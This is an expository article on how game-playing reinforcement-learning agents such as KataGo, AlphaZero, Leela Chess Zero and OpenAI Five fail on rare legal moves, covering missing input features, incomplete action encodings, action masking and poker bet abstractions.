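# Distribution shift and unrepresented actions in game-playing reinforcement-learning agents

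## How game-playing agents learn, and what they can leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and rewarding it according to the results. It has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, chess and some video games. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, nevertheless lost a game in which it let its opponent capture a large ring of its stones. A person who had played Go for a few months might have found the moves to save them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained the opponent, a program weak enough that amateurs beat it.

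Every move in that game was legal, and KataGo had trained under the same rules. Saying that the program "didn't understand" the ring explains very little, because a game-playing program has several separate parts. Each can fail to account for a legal move, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### States, observations and policies

The *agent* is the program that chooses the moves. The *state* is everything about the game that determines which moves are legal and what can follow. In chess, the state includes more than the arrangement of the pieces. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its starting square can no longer castle, even though the board looks the same as before.

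An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent as encoded input. *State aliasing* occurs when two different game states produce the same observation. The agent then has to treat them alike unless it can tell them apart by remembering earlier observations. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this perceptual aliasing and gives the example of a robot whose camera image of a door could come from many places in a building, each calling for a different action.

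An *action* is a choice the agent can make on its turn, and the *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in a given situation. The *reward* is the number that tells the agent how well it is doing. Board games typically pay it once, at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps following $\pi$,

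$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+r_1+r_2+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ \pi\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. (Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.) In chess or Go the sum comes down to the expected result of the game. Agents never have this quantity exactly. They have a *value estimate*, a prediction of the final result, and the prediction can be badly wrong while the agent goes on winning nearly all its games.

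### The AlphaZero training loop

KataGo's training follows the method that *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes for AlphaZero. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. The method uses *self-play*, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Training starts from a network with random weights and repeats the following steps.

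The network takes an encoded position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a single number $v$, the value estimate. A move's *prior* is the probability the network gives it before any search has examined it.

Search then improves on the proposal. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running many short simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves with a high prior, a high average value and few simulations so far, and then the network evaluates the position reached. The number of simulations a search runs before choosing a move is its count of *visits*. At the end of the search, the share of visits that went to each move at the root gives a revised estimate of how good that move is. This is usually better than the prior because it draws on evaluations from several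 moves further on. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging also helps, because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree.

Next, the program plays whole games against itself. It uses search to pick the moves for both sides, choosing each move with probability proportional to its visit count. Random noise added to the priors at the root makes the search try moves it would otherwise skip. The rules of the game determine the result, $z$.

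Finally the network learns from those games. Write $n_a$ for the share of visits that move $a$ received. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a n_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the priors towards the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games. In Go, Silver and colleagues ran this process for 21 million games and 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, which took 34 hours on thousands of specialised chips.

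The formula corrects the network only on positions that occur in the games. If the search never visits a move, that move's target is zero, so training lowers its prior further and the next search is even less likely to visit it. Root noise is meant to break this cycle, but it cannot do so everywhere.

The game result $z$ comes from two copies of a fallible player, so it can differ from the result under perfect play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared self-play positions with an oracle that gives the correct result, and found positions in which the player to move was lost under perfect play but went on to win because the other side failed to exploit its advantage. The network then learns from that game that the lost position was good. The experiments used only three random seeds and a limited sample of positions, so they show that this happens but are weaker evidence of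 how often.

Some game-playing agents act without searching through future moves. OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system in which five networks, one for each hero on a team, chose actions directly. A learning algorithm raised the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The system played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. This mix was meant to stop it from settling into one narrow style.

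### What self-play visits

An agent's *visitation distribution* records how often each state occurs in the games it trains on. It follows from the probability of a whole game. If $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ are the states and actions in order, then

$$P(\text{game})=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The last factor is the probability that an action leads to a given next position. Go and chess involve no chance, so this factor is 1 for the position the move produces, and how often a position occurs depends entirely on the players' choices. In self-play, one agent chooses the moves for both sides, so it never has to respond to a move it never plays.

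If a line of play requires four particular moves, and the agent makes each of them 1% of the time when it has the chance, the line comes up once in 100 million games, even if everything else in it is certain. At that rate, it would be expected to appear about 0.2 times in AlphaZero's entire Go training. But an outside opponent who wants to play those four moves can do so in every game.

An agent can play well from positions it never visited in training. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, so nearly every middle-game position is new to the network, but it plays most of them very well because they are made of familiar parts in familiar relations. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the states an agent met in training and those it meets in later play. It does harm when the result of a later game depends on something that training did little to make the network handle correctly.

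In a second attack, Wang and colleagues' program exploited the rule that a player in Go may pass instead of placing a stone, and that two passes in a row end the game. It induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of 250 such games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the estimate was wrong because these games were very unlike those of self-play. To check whether a neural network could judge these positions, they also tested the attacking program's own network, which predicted a 98.6% chance of victory when the true figure was 98.8%. This rules out the possibility that the positions are too hard for a network to evaluate. It fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the attacking network had trained on exactly this kind of game.

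Self-play can correct such weaknesses, because the copy on the other side of the board can exploit them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training runs are finite, however, and may end before the copy happens to find a particular weakness.

### Changed rules and rare legal play

People often use "new situations" to describe two different tests of an agent, one of which changes the game itself. While OpenAI was training its Dota 2 system, the game received an update about every two weeks, and an update can change what a spell does or how much damage a weapon deals. An agent trained before such a change had no chance to learn the new rules, so it would be odd to count its failure under them as a flaw.

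In the other test, the rules stay the same, but a player makes a legal move that leads to a position the agent has hardly ever seen. This second case is the main subject here. The agent could have learned the move's consequences at any time by trying it in the training environment, but its own habits kept it from doing so.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) draw the line more precisely in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call a state reachable if some policy would lead to it from the normal start with more than a tiny probability. Reachable states that the trained agent itself meets with more than that probability are on-policy, and the rest are off-policy. Any other state that the rules cover is unreachable. A change to the rules themselves falls outside this scheme, and Witty and colleagues would class it as transfer learning, the reuse of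 old skills on a new task. Murphy similarly distinguishes generalising across states in one environment from generalising across environments.

Rare legal play in Go or chess is off-policy in this sense. But much of the experimental evidence comes from unreachable states, because researchers can easily set them up in a simulator. In the video game Amidar, a player earns points by walking along the segments of a grid. Witty and colleagues started a trained agent from its usual position with one segment already filled in. The agent was, if anything, closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. No sequence of moves leads to that starting state, so the result shows that the agent's learning was brittle but not how often this would matter in ordinary play.

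In two-player games, whether the task has changed depends on whether the rules have changed. A new opponent changes how the environment responds, because the opponent is part of the environment from one player's point of view, but counting this as a change of task seems unhelpful. The opponent may play any legal move, and an agent built to play Go has to be able to respond to all of them. The passing attack on KataGo therefore did not change the task, since Wang and colleagues scored the games under the same computer-Go rules that KataGo had used in training.

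### Where a gap can lie

When an agent blunders after a rare legal move, the fault can lie in any of these places:

- The observation omits the feature. OpenAI Five for a time had no input for shrapnel zones, areas of falling projectiles that human players see on the screen.
- The action encoding omits the move. OpenAI's programmers fixed the lists of items that a hero would buy, so the network had no way to choose another.
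- Training rarely visits the situation, and the network's output there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.
- The network has learned a rule that works in nearly all its training games and is wrong in this position.
- Search does not look at the move, or gives it too few visits to discover what it does.

An *unrepresented action* is a legal action that the agent's encoding omits, or whose effects its inputs or learned features do not record. *Unexercised behaviour* is what an agent does in situations where training gave it little or no correction. An action can be fully represented and still lead to unexercised behaviour, as passing did for KataGo.

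The remedy depends on where the gap is. Suppose the input lacks a feature, so that two states look identical to the network, and one occurs 99 times as often as the other. If the common state always leads to a win (scored as 1) and the rare one to a loss (−1), the value estimate that minimises the squared error is their weighted average, $0.99-0.01=0.98$. More games won't change this estimate. Only a new input, or a memory that separates the two states, can do so. The design of the input has broader effects as well. *WallZero* (2026), which applies AlphaZero to the board game WallGo, cites work in which added game-specific features sped up learning in Go and improved play in chess.

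More games help with a situation that training rarely visits if they are set up to reach it. A wrong rule is harder to correct, because the network may learn a few extra examples as exceptions and keep applying the rule everywhere else.

Search partly protects against several of these faults but introduces one of its own. AlphaZero's search applies the exact rules of the game, so if it goes deep enough, it can play out the consequences of a feature that the network's input misses. OpenAI Five had no such search. But unless the game has finished, the search relies on the network's value estimate at the end of each line, including any mistakes in it. The search also skips some moves. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that earlier generations of programmers grew up with minimax, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack, and that Monte Carlo tree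 search broke with this by deliberately missing some. Extra visits will therefore help an agent whose priors were too low for a good move, but may do very little for one whose value estimate is wrong at the end of every line it searches.

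## State features missing from the agent's input

Suppose that two game states produce the same observation. The first makes up 99% of the cases and always ends in a loss, scored here as 0. The second makes up the other 1% and always ends in a win, scored as 1. The network has to give both states the same value estimate $v$, so its average squared error is

$$0.99\,v^2+0.01\,(1-v)^2 .$$

The derivative, $2v-0.02$, is zero at $v=0.01$. This estimate is nearly correct for the common state but wrong by 0.99 for the rare one, where the agent treats a certain win as a near-certain loss.

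Training on more games or using a larger network doesn't change such an estimate, because nothing in the network's input distinguishes the two cases. The average squared error at $v=0.01$ is only 0.0099, so a researcher who watched that number alone would think the network was doing very well.

The same averaging affects the policy. In AlphaZero's training, the best single set of priors for two aliased states is the average of their search visit shares, weighted by how often each state occurs. If the rarer state makes up 1% of the pair's occurrences, a move that gets every visit in that state and none in the other ends up with a prior of 1%.

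The 1% frequency applies only to the training games. If an opponent steers play into the rare state, a network that has stopped learning will be wrong by 0.99 every time. Retraining on an even mixture of the two states would move its estimate to 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both states.

Aliasing is harmless when the states that look identical to the agent have the same value and call for the same move. For example, a chess program plays just as well if its input omits the colour of the board. Omitting features that affect what can happen next causes problems, as it clearly did in Dota 2.

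### Shrapnel zones in Dota 2

In June 2018, OpenAI Five received about 20,000 numbers per step through a programming interface rather than the screen image, so its designers had to choose what to include. OpenAI reported that until shortly before then, they had left out shrapnel zones, the areas of falling projectiles mentioned in the previous section. The network's input therefore did not distinguish ground inside a zone from ground outside it.

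The agent nevertheless learned to walk out of active zones, though it did not learn to avoid entering them. OpenAI's explanation is that the input included the hero's health, which falls inside a zone. The agent could therefore use falling health to detect a zone, but only after the hero had entered it and taken damage. Entering a zone reduced the agent's reward, but because nothing in the observation marked the zone, training could only spread that penalty over every similar-looking step, most of which were safe.

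Falling health is also ambiguous, because heroes lose health in ordinary fights too. Some invented numbers show how little an ambiguous clue can be worth. Take the two states from the start of this section and add a signal that appears in 90% of the rare cases and 5% of the common ones. When the signal appears, the probability of the rare state is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.05}\approx0.15 .$$

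The best estimate rises from 0.01 to 0.15, so it is still wrong by 0.85 in the rare state. The signal is eighteen times as likely in the rare state as in the common one, but the common state occurs so much more often that most signals still come from it.

OpenAI mentions the shrapnel example only briefly, in a progress report, and gives no measurements or comparison with an agent that had the missing input. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested.

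### What the later OpenAI Five left out

By April 2019, a retrained and much-extended OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists its inputs as about 1,200 categorical values and 14,500 other numbers for each hero at each step. They include a small map of the area around the hero that marks area-of-effect spells, which should include shrapnel. The designers thought this feature was unlikely to matter much, so they first fed it in as a plain number to save engineering work and later added a better version beside the old one. The inputs also include each unit's health over the last 16 steps, or about two seconds, so the network could detect a sudden fall without relying on memory.

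Berner and colleagues concede that human players can find small pieces of information that the observations do not encode. They don't itemise them, but the list of inputs shows several places where different states must produce the same numbers:

- The input has room for 189 units, including 30 of each team's creeps (the minor soldiers that neither side controls). If more are visible, the network receives only those nearest to its own team's heroes.
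- It has room for two temporary effects on each unit that is not a hero, and ten on each hero.
- It gives the number of items left in the shop for only four kinds of item.
- It clips every continuous number at five standard deviations from that input's running average, so two more extreme values look identical.

Clipping is most likely to merge values that were rare in training, because the average and standard deviation come from the games the agent has played.

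These omissions are different from the fog that covers most of the Dota 2 map. Fog hides enemies from human players too, so it is part of the game and not a fault in the encoding. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the input repeats the hero's last visible details and adds the time since the hero was last seen.

Berner and colleagues did not think these omissions distorted the comparison with humans, and the victory over the champions suggests that they did little harm in normal play. But a match result, like an average error of 0.0099, is weak evidence about rare situations, because such situations have little effect on either.

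### What a chess board does not show

Two chess positions can have the same pieces on the same squares and still be different states, even though both players can see every piece. Suppose White has a pawn on e5, Black has a pawn on d5, and it is White's turn. If Black's pawn has just moved from d7 in one move, White may capture it *en passant*, as if it had advanced only one square, but only on this turn. White may not do this if the pawn came from d6.

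Repetition is even harder to infer from the board. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so a position with an extra queen may be an easy win on its first appearance and a draw on its third. A player may also claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The state therefore includes castling rights, any available en passant capture, a move counter and enough of the game's history to count repetitions.

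Programmers usually store chess positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that gives the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights, the en passant square and the counter for the fifty-move rule. According to the notation standard that Lichess quotes, the en passant square is included after every two-square pawn advance, even when no enemy pawn can capture en passant, so some identical states have different FENs. FEN doesn't include earlier positions, so it cannot record a repetition.

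Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks to play without search from FEN strings padded to 77 characters. Such a network receives the en passant square directly but has no way to count repetitions. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), which uses the same 77-character input, notes that this makes chess non-Markov, meaning that the current input doesn't contain everything that matters for future play. It gives threefold repetition and the fifty-move rule as examples. The fifty-move rule is an odd example, since FEN includes a counter for it. The counter also gives some information about repetition, because a position cannot occur for the third time until at least eight half-moves (moves by one player) have passed without a capture or pawn move. But a count of eight doesn't show whether those moves repeated earlier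 positions or led to new ones.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, supplies more history. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes its classical input as 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. Twelve planes mark the pieces by type and owner. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds on a Leela network, lists the rest. A thirteenth plane shows whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these thirteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 104. Of the last eight planes, four give castling rights, one gives the side to move and one gives the fifty-move counter. The other two are an unused grid of zeros and a grid of ones that helps the network locate the edge of the board.

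No plane in Leela's classical input format marks an available en passant capture. The network has to infer it by comparing the two latest positions, for example when a black pawn was on d7 in the previous position and is on d5 now. Leela's developers have changed the input over the years, and Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a format that lets the program flip and rotate the board. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) lists en passant information among the 112 numbers its Leela network receives for each square, so some Leela networks seem to receive this information directly.

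Czech, Blüml and colleagues, in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, started from a third encoding, with 39 planes. The table compares the three.

| Feature | Leela, classical format | Ruoss and colleagues | Czech and colleagues, original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling rights | Four planes | Text field | Four planes |
| En passant | Inferred from the previous position | Text field | One plane |
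| Repetition | One yes/no plane per position | None | Two planes |
| Fifty-move counter | One plane | Text field | One plane |
| Earlier play | Seven previous positions | None | Start and end squares of the last eight moves |

Even Leela's input lacks some information about repetition, because its repetition flags cover only the eight latest positions. If White can now move into a position that occurred twice about twenty moves ago, nothing in the input marks that move as an immediate draw. The network therefore gives the move the same prior as it would if the position had never occurred.

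Search can make up for this because the program around the network keeps the full record of the game. When search tries the move, it can find the repetition and score the result as a draw. By default, Leela scores even a second occurrence inside the search tree as a draw, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*. Its internal board also stores the en passant square, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, so search can consider the capture even if the network's input doesn't mark it.

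Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on much heavier search, left even more to the code outside its neural network. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that the network received no information about en passant or castling rights. The engine adjusted the network's output afterwards to allow for the fifty-move rule. An engine can evidently play very well with such gaps in its network's input, as long as other code applies the rules.

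### Loading a position without its history

People often give a chess program a single position instead of a game, for example to analyse a puzzle or test the program on an unusual position. The seven earlier positions that Leela Chess Zero takes as input then do not exist. By default, Leela makes up the missing ones when a user loads a non-standard position, but users can turn this off.

How much information is lost depends on how the software fills the missing planes. lczerolens, a code library for studying Leela's networks, can fill them with zeros or with copies of the current board. Neither shows that a pawn has just advanced two squares, so input in the classical format no longer indicates that an en passant capture is available. According to a comment in the library's code, the repetition flag might also be wrong without the full history.

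In *How Leela uses history planes*, Cooke (2018) describes discovering by accident that Leela could choose a different move when it wasn't given the game's earlier moves. Cooke had written a program that passed Leela only the current position, and Leela, playing White, blundered by advancing a pawn, which allowed Black to pin and win the queen with a bishop move to b4. When Cooke ran the same network in a chess interface that supplied the game's moves, it anticipated the pin and castled instead.

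Cooke then measured the network's prior for the bishop move in different versions of the position. When Black had just defended b4 by playing a pawn to a5, the prior was 18.4% with history and 0.74% without. When Black had defended b4 with a knight move instead, the figures were 19.3% and 0.31%. When Black's last move added no defender to b4, they were 0.06% and 0.12%. Cooke suggested that the network used the latest move to identify squares that had just gained a defender.

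This is a single informal observation, made with one network in one opening. Another forum member reported confirming it but gave no figures.

A reply in the same discussion points out that Leela had always trained with the history planes, so removing them gave it a kind of input it had not learned to use. On that reading, the missing history caused a distribution shift in the observations, even though the game state was ordinary. This explanation fits better than state aliasing because, in both runs, the board contained everything needed to see that the bishop move won the queen. The pawn on a5 defended b4 whether or not the network's input showed when it had arrived. The fair comparison would be with a network trained without history from the start.

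In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) filled a Leela network's history input with zeros, copies of the current board or an invented history. The network's output barely changed in most positions, but in some it changed a great deal, for reasons they could not identify. They then trained the network further so that it behaved the same with or without history. The new version was as strong as the original, both on their chess puzzles and in games between the two.

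So most of what the history planes contribute to Leela's play can be learned from the current board. Jenner and colleagues suggest that history may save computation, since the opponent's last move makes new threats easier to spot. A network may still need history in some positions. Few puzzles or games depend on a third repetition, so a network that always got repetition wrong could still match the original on both tests. A similar doubt applies to *Chessformer* (2026), which kept some auxiliary inputs for compatibility with Leela's software and reports that they had no noticeable effect on performance in early experiments.

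The engine can also discard history that the network would have used. To save time, Leela caches evaluations and reuses them when a position comes up again. By default, according to Leela Chess Zero, the cache ignores how the game reached the position, so search may reuse an evaluation the network made for a different history. The software around the network causes this aliasing, so improving the network's input would not prevent it.

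### Memory and added inputs

OpenAI Five had a memory layer called an LSTM, which carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next, so its choices could depend on everything it had observed so far. This helps when an enemy walks into the fog, because the network received the enemy's position a moment before. It would have helped much less with the shrapnel zones, which were never included in the observations and affected them only once they did damage.

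Learning what to remember is a separate difficulty. Berner and colleagues computed each training update over a window of 16 steps, about two seconds of play. The agent's memory could last longer, but no update traced a mistake back to an observation from before the window, so the agent could learn to remember something for several minutes only indirectly.

In chess, the designer can avoid this problem by giving the agent every move of the game. ALLIE, a network that *Chessformer* describes, takes the sequence of moves as its input. From the normal starting position, that sequence determines the castling rights, the en passant square, the fifty-move counter and every repetition. However, the network must reconstruct the board from the moves, and a position given without its move history has no natural encoding.

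The direct remedy is to add the missing feature. Designers don't have to start training again to do so. Berner and colleagues made more than twenty changes to OpenAI Five during its ten months of training, most of which altered its observations, and called the technique surgery. Suppose the layer that receives the inputs $x$ computes $Wx$. To add new inputs $x'$, they extended the weights with zeros:

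$$\begin{bmatrix}W & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\x'\end{bmatrix}=Wx .$$

The new weights start at zero, so the network's behaviour is unchanged at first and it keeps the skill it already has. Training then moves the weights away from zero if the new inputs prove useful. The team used this method to add inputs such as the time until certain monsters would appear and the temporary effects on units other than heroes.

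Surgery lets the network tell the states apart, but the network still has to learn that the difference matters. If self-play hardly ever produces the rare state, the new weights will get almost no training. In that case, training also has to include games that use the new input.

Czech and colleagues measured how much a richer input can improve a chess agent. They added planes for facts such as the difference in material, which pieces were giving check and whether the players had bishops on opposite colours. They also removed the player's colour and the move number. The new input raised the agent's Elo rating by 96.7 points, with an uncertainty of 30.4, which corresponds to an expected score of about 64% against the agent with the old input. Combining the new input with a change to how the network predicts results increased the gain to 180 points.

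This is good evidence that the choice of input matters, but it does not measure how much a missing state feature harms play. The original input already had planes for en passant, castling and repetition, and the network could have calculated every added feature from that input. Czech and colleagues argue that the new planes helped because the network no longer had to do so. Their networks also learned from more than a million games between strong human players, so the gain might be different in self-play.

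The experiment shows that a network may make poor use of information in its input. KataGo has an input for superko, Go's ban on repeating an earlier position of the whole board, but can still use that input poorly.

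## Legal actions missing from the agent's encoding or its model of the opponent

Even an agent that receives every relevant feature of the state may be unable to make a legal move. Its designers choose the form of its output as well as its input. A legal action can be missing in three ways:

- The agent cannot express the action, because its output has no entry for it.
- The output has an entry, but training never let the agent choose it.
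- The agent's model of its opponent lacks the action, so it has no prepared reply.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself, so if it lacks an action, it usually has no experience of opponents using that action either.

### Encoding every chess move

AlphaZero's output for chess is an 8×8×73 block of numbers, one for each of 4,672 moves. The 8×8 part gives the square a piece leaves, and the 73 planes give the ways it can move from there. Silver and colleagues assign 56 planes to straight-line moves (eight directions, up to seven squares) and eight to knight moves. The last nine cover underpromotion, in which a pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a knight, bishop or rook instead of a queen. Each of those pieces needs three planes because the pawn may advance straight ahead or capture to either side. A pawn that reaches the far side with a move from any other plane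 becomes a queen.

More than half of these entries can never be legal, mostly because they would move a piece off the board. The remaining 1,858 are 1,456 straight-line moves, 336 knight moves and 66 underpromotions. Together they let the network express every legal chess move.

Suppose that a designer had left out the nine underpromotion planes because a queen is nearly always the best choice. The agent would probably win about as many games as before. But sometimes a new queen leaves the opponent with no legal move and no check, which is a draw by stalemate, while a new rook would win. The agent could not choose the rook. If its search took the opponent's moves from the same list, it would also fail to foresee an opponent promoting to a knight with check. (Having an entry doesn't guarantee that search will pay a move any attention, either.)

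The layout of the output seems to matter much less than whether it is complete. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, and the final result was almost identical, although training was slightly slower.

### Actions and scripts in OpenAI Five

Dota 2 players can aim at any point on the map, so no finite list can contain every action. In June 2018, OpenAI divided the possibilities into about 170,000 actions per hero, of which roughly 1,000 were valid at a typical moment.

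The later version that Berner and colleagues describe splits each choice into parts. The network first picks one of up to 30 primary actions, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. It also outputs one of 4 short delays, one of 189 units as a target, and one of 81 positions on a 9×9 grid. The grid is centred on the hero or on the chosen unit. The number of combinations is therefore

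$$30\times4\times189\times81=1{,}837{,}080 .$$

Many of these combinations are invalid, and many others differ only in a part that the primary action does not use. In the two games against the world champions, the average number of actions available to a hero ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

Because of the grid, the network cannot take some legal actions, such as aiming a spell between two grid points. This probably makes little difference, because a nearby point usually has much the same effect. Leaving a whole kind of decision to a script is a more serious limitation. OpenAI Five's programmers wrote fixed rules for which items to buy, which abilities to improve, which items to keep ready for use, and how to control the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

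Berner and colleagues say that most of these scripts remained because the team had started with a small set of learned actions and gradually added more. They believed the agent could become stronger without the scripts, but it had already reached superhuman strength with them.

Adding an action to the output did not always work, either. Sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use the new action, because it helped in only a few situations and the agent had not yet found them. The agent then also failed to learn parts of the game that depended on using the action well.

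Teleporting caused a related problem. Players use most unit-targeting actions in fights, but they teleport to move a hero across the map, which they do much less often. When a single output chose the target for both, the frequent fighting actions dominated its training. Berner and colleagues therefore gave teleporting a separate output.

### What masking does to learning

An output that covers every situation contains many actions that are illegal in the current one. Programs usually *mask* these actions, setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. AlphaZero does this with illegal moves. OpenAI Five's programmers wrote filters that removed a primary action if, for example, the hero had no valid target nearby or a spell was still recharging.

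Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how masking changes what a network learns. A policy gradient algorithm, the kind that OpenAI Five used, adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. The network gives each action a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If the agent takes action $j$ and receives a reward of 1, the update changes the score of action $i$ in proportion to

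$$\begin{cases}1-p_i & \text{if } i=j,\\ -p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With four equally likely actions, a reward for the first one changes their scores by 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is illegal, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, so its probability falls to zero and the others rise to a third each. The same reward then gives changes of 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's score therefore gets no update from experience in that state.

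Masking illegal actions helps a great deal when they outnumber legal ones. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which the agent first has to pick the map square of the unit it wants to command. There were usually two such units, so a random choice would find one 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only about 0.35% on a 24×24 map. With masking, agents earned an average reward of 40 on all four map sizes. Other agents instead received a penalty for each invalid action. The best of these also reached 40 on the smallest map, but on the three larger ones no size of penalty gave an average above 1.

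The researchers then removed the mask from agents that had trained with it. The average reward fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents chose a square without a valid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Training had done little to discourage those choices because the mask had always ruled them out.

This lack of training does no harm for illegal actions as long as the mask stays on. But a filter that was too strict would have the same effect on a legal action. The network would have an output for the action, but its score would depend entirely on training in states where the filter allowed it. If somebody later fixed the filter, the agent might overuse the action or ignore it until further training corrected the score.

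Some programs apply the mask when they choose an action but not when they compute the update. In the four-action example, rewarding the first action then lowers the masked action's score by 0.25. If the masked action was in fact legal, training would lower its score even though the agent had never tried it.

### Pajkatt's early magic wand

OpenAI encountered this kind of gap in August 2017, when its earlier one-against-one Dota 2 bot played professionals at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot trained with item builds (plans for what a hero will buy) from a few dozen that its programmers had approved. The programmers also picked which of these builds it used in its matches against humans.

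On 7 August, the bot beat a professional called Pajkatt two games to one. In the game he won, Pajkatt bought a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains charges when an enemy uses abilities within its owner's sight, and the owner can spend the charges to recover health. Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and healed himself with the wand and other items. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand.

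The bot lost because its training opponents could not buy an early wand, not because the whitelist kept it from buying one itself. Its estimates of who would win a fight came from games in which no enemy could recover that way at that stage, so they were too optimistic when an enemy had a wand. Every purchase was legal, and a human player who knew what a wand did could have allowed for it.

OpenAI added Pajkatt's build to the training whitelist. On Wednesday the bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0, and on Thursday it beat Sumail, the top one-against-one player, 6–0. These results don't isolate the effect of the new build, because the bot had also trained for longer and OpenAI had changed other parts of it. OpenAI doesn't report a rematch against an early wand.

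Another hint that the bot learned something about wands came from Sumail, who noticed that it had started casting its damaging spells from outside the enemy's vision. This prevents the enemy's wand from gaining a charge, a rule OpenAI's team had not known about. The bot may have learned the trick from the new build, but it could also have learned it from any approved build in which a wand appeared later in the game.

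Visitors to the same championship soon found other ways to beat the bot. Adding one build covers only that build, and players can combine items in far more ways than a programmer can list. So for OpenAI Five, the programmers kept the scripted builds but varied them at random during training, deleting some items and inserting others in proportion to how often human players bought them for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games.

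The agent still saw few examples of items that humans rarely buy. Random changes also tend to make a carefully designed build worse, as Berner and colleagues acknowledge, so many of the opponents it saw using unusual items were weakened. An expert who has worked out a strong use for an unusual item is a harder test. Even so, Berner and colleagues report that the final agent played well against humans who used a wide variety of items.

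### Poker bets outside the model

Researchers have studied missing opponent actions most thoroughly in poker. Most of the poker programs in this work compute an approximate *equilibrium* (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own) instead of using reinforcement learning. But like the Dota 2 bot, they prepare for a limited set of actions, and an opponent may choose one outside it.

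In no-limit poker, a player may bet any whole number of chips they have. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, according to Brown and Sandholm (2017) in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Programmers therefore solve a smaller version called an *abstraction*, which may allow only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot (the money already staked) and the full pot. Brown and Sandholm (2015) point out in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which actions to include without first solving the game, and that the game is too large to solve without leaving some out.

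If an opponent bets three quarters of the pot and the program's abstraction omits that size, its strategy contains no reply. The simplest remedy is to treat the bet as the nearest size in the abstraction. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets*, showed that this can make the program very easy to exploit.

A simplified bet shows why. Suppose that the opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and bets $x$ times the pot, and that the program can only call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). If the program calls with probability $c$, a bet with the worthless hand wins the pot with probability $1-c$ and loses $x$ with probability $c$. This bluff breaks even when

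$$(1-c)-cx=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+x}.$$

The program should therefore call a half-pot bet two thirds of the time and a full-pot bet half of the time. Now suppose that it knows only those two sizes and rounds to the nearest. An opponent who bluffs with 0.76 of the pot gets the reply to a full-pot bet, so the program folds half of the time. On average, the bluff earns

$$0.5\times1-0.5\times0.76=0.12$$

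of the pot, when it should earn nothing. The opponent can repeat this whenever the chance comes up, and the program will go on giving the same reply.

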